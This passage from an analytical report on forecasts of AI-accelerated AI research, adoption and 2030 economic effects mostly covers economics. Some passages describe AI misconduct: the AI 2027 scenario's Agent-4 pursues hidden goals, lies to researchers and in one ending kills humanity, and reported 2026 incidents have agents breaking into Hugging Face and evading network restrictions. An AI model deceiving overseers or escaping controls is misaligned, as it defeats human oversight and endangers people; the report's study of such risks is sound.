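Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so r = 1, which is on the boundary. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. The table shows the value of r each would imply if research effort still tripled.

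| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, frontier-sized models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimate of r was similarly wide, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reviewed a study by Erdil and colleagues, which it considered the most detailed on returns to software research. The DeepMind paper concluded that the returns might be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence was inconclusive.

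These estimates rely on limited data. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement left after they account for extra computation, but companies have published little about the computation behind their models since 2024. Research effort is also uncertain. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but nobody outside the companies knows how much weight to give each. If AI agents have recently added a lot of research effort and efficiency has not grown faster in response, r is lower than the older figures suggest.

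### AI 2027 as a worked story

*AI 2027* turns this loop into a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its main measure of AI's effect is a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier |
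|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solve well-specified coding problems quickly | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Design and run experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with people adding some judgment | 10 |
| August 2027 | Outperform the best human AI researchers | 25 |
| September 2027 | Do research as 300,000 copies, each thinking 50 times faster than a person | 50 |
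| November 2027 | Outperform the best researchers by a vast margin | 250 |
| December 2027 | Far outperform people at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

OpenBrain trains its first important model, Agent-1, to be especially good at AI research. Agent-2 follows in January 2027 and keeps learning from new data every day. China steals a copy in February, and the race between China and the United States makes it harder for anyone to slow down. By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped find two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason without writing its thoughts down as text, and the other trains a model to reproduce quickly what it could previously work out only slowly. The resulting Agent-3 automates coding.

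The story does include bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 top coders working at 30 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times faster than with people alone, because it is still hard to choose which experiments to run and they use scarce computing power. By June, algorithmic progress is 10 times faster, but better algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which is still growing at its usual rate. Overall progress is therefore about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times normal.

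The authors dated each milestone by estimating how long people alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then dividing by the expected speed-up from AI. At an average speed-up of 10 times, for example, five months would cover about four years of human research. The method depends heavily on these speed-ups, and nobody has observed anything like the later ones. The authors thought progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

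By September, Agent-4 has developed goals that conflict with the company's. Researchers find that it has been lying about work that could expose those goals, and OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using it. The American government deploys the company's AI widely, robots multiply, and the AI eventually kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain returns to a weaker model, brings in outside researchers, and adopts a design whose reasoning people can read. The company still builds a superintelligence, but this one obeys a small committee of executives and officials.

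### Revised dates and a newer model

*AI 2027* uses 2027 as the single most likely year, not as the median, which has equal odds on either side. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. By publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s.

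In July 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, made changes that moved its median forecast for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. At the end of that year, it published a new model that follows the automation of coding, then of "research taste" (the skill of choosing good experiments), and finally the progress that automated research produces. The new model put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than the earlier one had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

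Newer data, by contrast, imply earlier dates in any model based on the trend in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The group's newest work is a project called *AI 2040*, according to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland.

### Models with computing power and the wider economy

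Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) gives computing power a larger role. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. As the effective compute of the largest training run rises, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks. Some of those tasks are in chip design and software research, so automating them raises effective compute further. AI also increases economic output and attracts investment, which pays for more chips.

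Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Its length depends on how much more effective compute the second system needs. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, if the second system needed 10,000 times as much, takeoff would take four years if AI did not speed up progress. If AI doubled the average pace, takeoff would take two years. Davidson's central estimate was about three years, with a lot of probability on both much shorter and much longer takeoffs.

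In this framework, AI progress can accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, but only if r is above 1 for software alone. Davidson calls this a "software-only singularity". *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that growth can also become explosive when r is not above 1 in any single field of research, because progress in one field helps the others.

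A made-up example with two fields shows how. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software raises the yearly amount of new software progress by 0.8 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in hardware raises new hardware progress by 0.5 percent. Both numbers are below 1, so each field would slow down on its own. Now add the effect of each field on the other, b from software to hardware and c from hardware to software. Together, they accelerate if

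b · c > (1 − 0.8) · (1 − 0.5) = 0.1.

With b = c = 0.4, the left side is 0.16, so the combined system accelerates. The full model has more fields and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

In a simple simulation fitted to AI trends, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This result depends on full automation of software research, which no company has achieved. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by deriving its conditions from how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, which is already observable.

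### What could hold the loop back

The most immediate constraint is computing power for experiments, because the supply of chips would not grow a thousandfold if the number of AI researchers did. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and training other than final training runs.

How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power for experiments. Let L be the amount of research labour and E the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. If the two substitute fairly well, research effort might be √(L · E), and raising L to 1,000 while E stays at 1 would multiply effort by 32. If they substitute poorly, effort might be 2/(1/L + 1/E), and the same increase would slightly less than double it. Whitfill and Wu used differences in the prices of labour and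 computing power to try to determine which formula is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

Some work also takes time regardless of how clever the researchers are. People have to build data centres and make chips, and a long training run has to finish before anyone knows the result. If a tenth of a project's time can't be shortened, finishing everything else instantly makes the project only ten times faster. Dividing up the work has a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only as far as they can do different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume this is possible with any number of researchers. The article still forecasts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence for one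 is weaker than it looks.

Ideas also get harder to find. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly and then slow down. Some kinds of improvement also have a ceiling. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip is 50 percent efficient, it can be improved at most twofold. They therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until AI runs out of the improvements it is good at finding.

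Algorithmic gains that appear only at large scale would also hold the loop back. Many models multiply algorithmic efficiency A by training computation T to get capability, so gains in one can make up for a lack of the other. In an extreme version of the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found, capability would instead be

C = min(A, T) · T.

With T fixed, raising A above T would then add nothing. A software-only intelligence explosion would stop almost immediately, even if r had looked high in historical data gathered while both A and T were rising.

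An acceleration could also stay narrow, because current training methods suit tasks whose results can be checked, such as improving an algorithm. Economic change requires wider abilities too, so a scenario for 2030 cannot assume that faster AI research will bring equally fast economic change.

None of these constraints rules out acceleration. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. If research taste is the bottleneck this year and AI acquires it next year, the delay is short. Chip production and power station construction are harder to speed up in this way before 2030.

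### Is it happening yet?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is self-reported and relies on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

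The two findings are consistent. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace this way. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar threshold. They say planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. They regard this automation as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains, but companies have competitive reasons not to share data on it.

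OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term means a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

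Cunningham and colleagues try to use such reports to test the loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points. With r = 1, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point raises research effort by about 15 percent. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises research effort roughly tenfold, so R rises in proportion to A.

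Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over that period to meet the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, or about 9 percent per point, and even this is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it appears to be strengthening.

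This conclusion depends on r, however. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, which the staff estimate of 9 percent would exceed. But making engineers four times as productive raises total research effort by less than four times, because research also depends on experiments. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what to measure, and companies could publish most of the missing numbers without revealing how their models work.

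Other company data suggest that AI's role is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. In a comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. The larger share of computing power shows that OpenAI expects agents to be useful, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up research.

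Naam is sceptical for this reason. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although later figures, which run to October, show some improvement. Broad AI capability has not clearly accelerated either. Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, compared with 14 or 15 on its trend since 2024.

AI could be contributing to its own development even if the trend is steady. In the idea-production equation, research effort must keep growing to hold the growth rate steady, and some of that extra effort may now come from AI. This would explain both the companies' reports and the lack of a visible acceleration. It would also mean that steady progress increasingly depends on AI.

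Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event from the survey's, since a system could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

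### Choosing to go slower

The equations so far have no term for a decision to slow down, but AI companies made several such decisions in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

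A second, broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent had evaded network restrictions during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

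New models still appeared soon afterwards. Epoch was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November, but OpenAI may have trained much of it before the pause, so its appearance does not show when full training restarted.

Short pauses make little difference to a scenario for 2030. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a complete two-week stop in development leaves it about 8 percent lower on any later date. Developers may recover some of that loss, because they can keep installing chips during a pause. By contrast, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven cut the projected horizon for January 2030 about thirtyfold in the example based on Mythos Preview.

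Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a lasting change of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed outside evaluators working within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, but neither company can coordinate the industry's pace alone. In February 2026, Anthropic had weakened its earlier promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over competitors.

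Political support for pacing was also limited. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

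Few scenarios include this kind of choice. *AI 2027* does so most directly. Its two endings depend on whether one company continues with a dangerous model, but superintelligence arrives in both. The OECD's stalled path allows for hostile policy, but the British scenarios leave out action by the UK government.

Opposition to data centres may also slow AI, even if nobody decides to slow it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. If algorithms improve mainly alongside larger training runs, such cancellations would slow AI research as well as construction.

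## How quickly capable AI comes into use

An AI system that reviews contracts well adds nothing to national output until people use it to review contracts, and how much it adds then depends on how many of them do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, put this into a formula. Summed over all tasks t in the economy,

gain in productivity = Σ ωₜ · aₜ · gₜ,

where ωₜ is the task's share of all work, aₜ is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and gₜ is how much more productive AI makes those workers. Suppose that a task makes up 10 percent of all work and that AI makes its users 20 percent more productive. If a tenth of the workers use it, total productivity rises by 0.2 percent. If nine-tenths do, it rises by 1.8 percent. The AI is the same in both cases.

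Better AI also attracts more users, since people take it up when the gain exceeds the trouble of learning it and dealing with rules on confidential data. But AI's capability only loosely predicts its use. Bick and colleagues compared American workers' actual use of AI with published scores that predict, mostly from what AI can do, which tasks it will affect. The scores explained between 7 and 44 percent of the variation in use across tasks. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills, while people with a lot of freedom in how they work used it more.

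In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave, on average, a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Most still expected economic growth to stay fairly close to its historical trend, and they cited delays in adoption as one reason.

### The adoption curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people use them at first, then many take them up within a short time, and finally growth slows because only the reluctant are left. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

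F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−s(t − t₀))),

where F is the share of users in year t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling, and s is the speed. Getting from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/s years.

Adoption follows this shape if people learn from existing users, or if most people face moderate costs and only a few face very low or very high ones. Bick and colleagues found signs of learning. People who have used generative AI for longer use it for more tasks, and those whose jobs include a task for which AI is widely used are more likely to use it for their other tasks. One explanation is that workers first learn to use AI where the benefit is obvious, then find it easy to try on other tasks.

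Early data are a poor guide to how widely firms will eventually use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and about 22 percent expected to be using it six months later. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, reaches 73 percent of firms at the end of 2030. If half of all firms never find a use for AI, the ceiling is 50 percent, and a curve through the same points reaches 47 percent by that date.

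The curve is just as sensitive to the second reading. If that reading turned out to be 20 percent instead of 22, the first curve would reach only 45 percent in 2030. A two-point difference is hard to rule out when about 10 percent of businesses answer the survey. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), actual use moved between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026.

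### From firms to tasks

The Census survey counts a firm as a user if it used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks, so one person in marketing who drafts advertisements with a chatbot is enough. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer functions, such as sales or IT. Among firms whose workers use it, 65 percent report three or fewer kinds of task, most often writing and editing.

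In a hypothetical group of 100 equal-sized firms, each firm has ten kinds of task that suit AI. If 18 of the firms use AI for three of these tasks each, they use it for 54 of the 1,000 tasks across all firms, or 5.4 percent of the work that suits AI. If only half the workers doing those 54 tasks use AI for them, the share falls to 2.7 percent.

Large firms use AI more than small ones, so weighting the answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* raises the share from 18 to 32 percent. With the other assumptions unchanged, AI then helps with 0.32 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.8 percent of suitable work. The ten tasks and the one-half are invented, but only very different numbers would bring the result near 18 percent.

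Asking workers directly gives a higher figure. Bick and colleagues showed people the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used it for their jobs, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks had an adoption rate above 50 percent, and none had reached 70 percent. The published distribution implies that workers on average used AI for roughly a fifth of the tasks they did.

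That is about four times the result of the worked case, partly because workers use AI in ways that their firms don't report. It also counts any regular help, so an analyst who has AI tidy up the summary of a report she wrote herself would count as using it for the whole task. Weekly hours of AI use, a stricter measure, have been flat since November 2024 among those who use it at work. The flat average may hide some growth in individual workers' use, because newcomers probably use AI less than experienced users and pull the average down.

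### Why the surveys disagree

Published figures for AI adoption in the United States range from under a fifth to over three-quarters, even for about the same date. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys: the Census Bureau's, the worker survey used by Bick and colleagues, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, whose respondents are senior executives. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) adds a figure based on company spending. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so its customers are not a representative sample of American firms.

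| Source | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | Workers at such firms | 32% |
| Worker survey | November 2025 | Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Ramp | January 2026 | Businesses using AI, from spending data | 46.6% |
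| Executive survey | November 2025 | Workers at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

Allen attributes much of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18 percent and the executives' 78 percent to firm size. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9 percent with 250 or more employ over half of the workforce. Yet weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest probably comes from how the surveys phrase their questions, which firms they reach and who answers. Executives, for instance, may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also concludes that such differences come mostly from measurement.

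Reported AI use in the Census series depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, the bureau changed this to "in any of its business functions", and reported use almost doubled. Joining the two series in one chart makes the effect of the new wording look like a surge in AI use.

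But use was growing before the change. Under the old wording, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, an increase of 68 percent. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fits a trend line to the old series. The line steepens from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024, though he chose the turning point to suit the data. His chart of the newer series, which runs to 9 August 2026, shows roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI.

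### The slow case

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They distinguish between inventing methods, such as large language models, developing products, and adopting those products, and they argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed. Even if invention became arbitrarily fast, they would expect the economic effects to take decades.

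Safety is one limit on how quickly capable AI comes into use. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis detection tool from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool could use a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

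Regulators require this kind of caution for medical devices, and the EU's AI Act requires it for other high-risk uses. Sarma and colleagues list liability as another factor that slows adoption. A hospital that acts on a wrong diagnosis is still liable for it, so its lawyers will want more evidence than a better test score.

In less dangerous work, the main limit on how quickly AI comes into use is the need to reorganise. The economic historian Paul David found that electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who electrified their existing plants saved little. The large gains came once they laid out whole factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training. Industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

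Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar experiments. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI product has to improve through trial and error on the job, often separately in each company. Developers of self-driving cars spent two decades on this process because they could expand road trials only as fast as safety allowed. By contrast, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

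Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe a productivity J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 staff off their normal work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls by about 10 percent, and national accounts mostly do not record the new procedures as an investment. In later years all 100 people work the new way and produce, say, 20 percent more.

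The J-curve can explain why AI has had so little visible effect on national productivity, but it is hard to test in the early years, because productivity would be flat both if firms were investing in reorganisation and if AI were a disappointment. Data showing that firms spend a lot of time on retraining and redesign would support the theory.

### The fast case

People who expect fast diffusion point out that software needs no new factories. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market release, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chatbots can be free, while PCs were expensive. They also note that most of those adults used AI rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours in 2024. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the PC.

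Competition is another reason to expect fast adoption, since a firm that ignores a useful tool may lose customers to one that uses it. Some companies already pressure employees to use AI. Shopify expects every employee to use it effectively, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

Even under pressure from management, workers still need time to learn to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The number of pull requests barely changed when he announced the target. It rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. The company met its target in the tenth month, which is very fast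 compared with electrification.

The case for rapid adoption depends most on what future systems can do. A sufficiently capable AI might ease its own adoption by reading a company's records, rewriting its old software and training its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Because of this possibility, Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on historical gaps between invention and use. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

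Narayanan and Kapoor can counter this by pointing again to unwritten knowledge, and to companies' reluctance to share private data. A system that learned on the job could pick up such knowledge as a new employee does, but building one would require the breakthrough in continuous learning that the OECD's accelerating path assumes. Even a very capable system would not make a drug trial much shorter or settle who is liable for its mistakes. The case for fast adoption is therefore stronger for office work than for medicine or construction.

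In terms of the adoption curve, the two sides disagree about s. In the slow case, s reflects how fast organisations change, and capability hardly affects it. In the fast case, s rises with capability. Starting from 5 percent of suitable tasks at the end of 2025, with a ceiling of 100 percent, the logistic formula gives these shares for the end of 2030:

- 8 percent, if getting from 10 to 90 percent takes 40 years, a pace suggested by electrification.
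- 39 percent, if s is 0.5 throughout, the speed implied by what firms expected for mid-2026.
- 93 percent, if s is 0.5 until the end of 2028 and then jumps to 2 because AI handles its own integration.

Two people could agree that a highly capable system will exist by the end of 2028, yet one could hold the first of these views and the other the last. Korinek and colleagues therefore give diffusion a separate number in their 2030 model.

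Sarma and colleagues think the dispute may be hard to settle gradually, because today's systems cannot yet integrate themselves. One partial test is whether better models shorten the time firms need to learn. Three new frontier models came out during a study by He and colleagues. The researchers could not distinguish the models' effects, but the company's logs did not record which model each developer used.

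### From use to output

AI use can also grow without producing much commercial value. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey from May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. Tinkoff and colleagues write that organisations are still trying to turn more of individual workers' gains from AI into gains for the company.

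Even in companies that were scaling agents, the agents had not spread far. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which summarises the same survey, gives the highest share for any function as 12 percent, in IT, and the share for manufacturing as 3 percent. The survey also relies on self-reports from 1,719 respondents, and people judge the effects of AI badly. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to prefer records of actual work to self-reports.

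Software development offers the best records of AI use. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI contributed to about 90 percent of pull requests by April 2026. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the increase in developers' output, and the additional code changes were larger than earlier ones. But developers chose when to start using AI, and the increase was 1.5-fold under stricter controls for the calendar month. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

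The gains came mostly in newer code, with hardly any in the old code the company had built up over many years. Factory owners had similar trouble when they put electric motors into buildings designed for steam. The pattern in the code suggests that young firms may benefit first, and that AI may spread partly as they take business from older ones.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each new user of AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing users with people who had adopted AI without its showing in the data. The estimated effect shrinks at each step toward a finished product:

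| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

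Y = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the code that AI helps to produce and H is the human effort that follows. Both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by 24 percent. If A becomes infinite, Y rises by only 26 percent. At that point, better coding models add almost nothing unless AI also takes over some of the human work.

The number of new applications in the Apple, Google and Chrome app stores has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not. The extra applications may be poor, or users may need time to find them. These data leave out software that companies write for themselves, which can be valuable without being downloaded from an app store. AI is also more advanced in software than in other fields, so these results may not apply elsewhere.

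The bottleneck may be starting to move. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each human reviewer doubled, and AI reviewers soon covered more of the code than people did. People increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which suggests that quality held up. However, that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

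## What partial automation does to output, wages and jobs by 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues built an economic model of how AI use could affect wages and jobs in the United States under three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme. The Anthropic Institute, which published their paper, belongs to Anthropic, a company that sells AI. Outside economists including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Ben Moll commented on a draft but were not asked to endorse its conclusions, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive page accompanying the paper.

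The model has 44 equations, which a computer solves for each month up to January 2030. But a few multiplications approximate many of its results and make it easier to see which assumptions matter.

### Tasks, workers and machines

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks that people do repeatedly, such as reviewing contracts. AI spreads through each task one instance at a time, so in 2030 only some contracts go through AI.

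Workers belong to one of two groups, and AI affects only the tasks of the first. This group, the cognitive occupations, covers management, professional, sales and office jobs and includes 62 percent of American workers. The other 38 percent work in construction, cleaning, transport, personal care and similar jobs. The split is crude, since registered nurses, for example, count as cognitive workers, yet Anthropic's page lists nursing as a job that displaced programmers might take up.

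A lawyer still earns the money for a review when AI helps her do it, but if AI automates the review, her firm pays for software and computing power instead. All the money that used to pay for her time then goes to the owners of capital, even if the software is only slightly cheaper than she was. Automation can also create new cognitive tasks for people, such as checking how well an AI system sorts patients by urgency.

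The economy takes time to adjust to partial automation. Automated work needs more capital, such as computers, and the owners of capital can charge more when demand for it jumps. People who lose cognitive jobs have to look for new ones, often in occupations where they have no experience. Pay in cognitive jobs falls only gradually, so employers lay people off in the meantime.

The main assumptions for the start of 2030 are these:

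| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of a job search outside one's own group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

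A log gain of 0.45 means that AI makes a task e^0.45 = 1.57 times as productive, or cuts its cost by 36 percent. A search weight of 0.17 means that a former analyst looking for manual work is 17 percent as likely to find it as an experienced manual worker. Korinek and colleagues derived this normal value from how often unemployed Americans change groups when they find work.

All three scenarios start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of work and people used it for 10 percent of that work. The first figure comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work. The second comes from the Census Bureau's business surveys, but it was lowered because firms that use AI do so for only some of their tasks.

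The values for 2030 are assumptions, though some have a historical basis. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat application look like automation, as does about three-quarters of its use through other software. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, then appeared about half as fast as tasks were automated until 2017. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which is more severe than either period.

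In the extreme scenario, changing occupation is also about four times as hard as normal. Korinek and colleagues give some reasons for a lower weight. Unemployed managers and professionals leave cognitive work less often than sales and office staff do, and many people searching at once would compete for jobs that don't exist yet. The extreme scenario also assumes that employers outside the cognitive group advertise missing positions faster, which has the opposite effect.

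### A rule for productivity

To a first approximation, AI raises total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, by

TFP gain = labour share × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × log gain per task.

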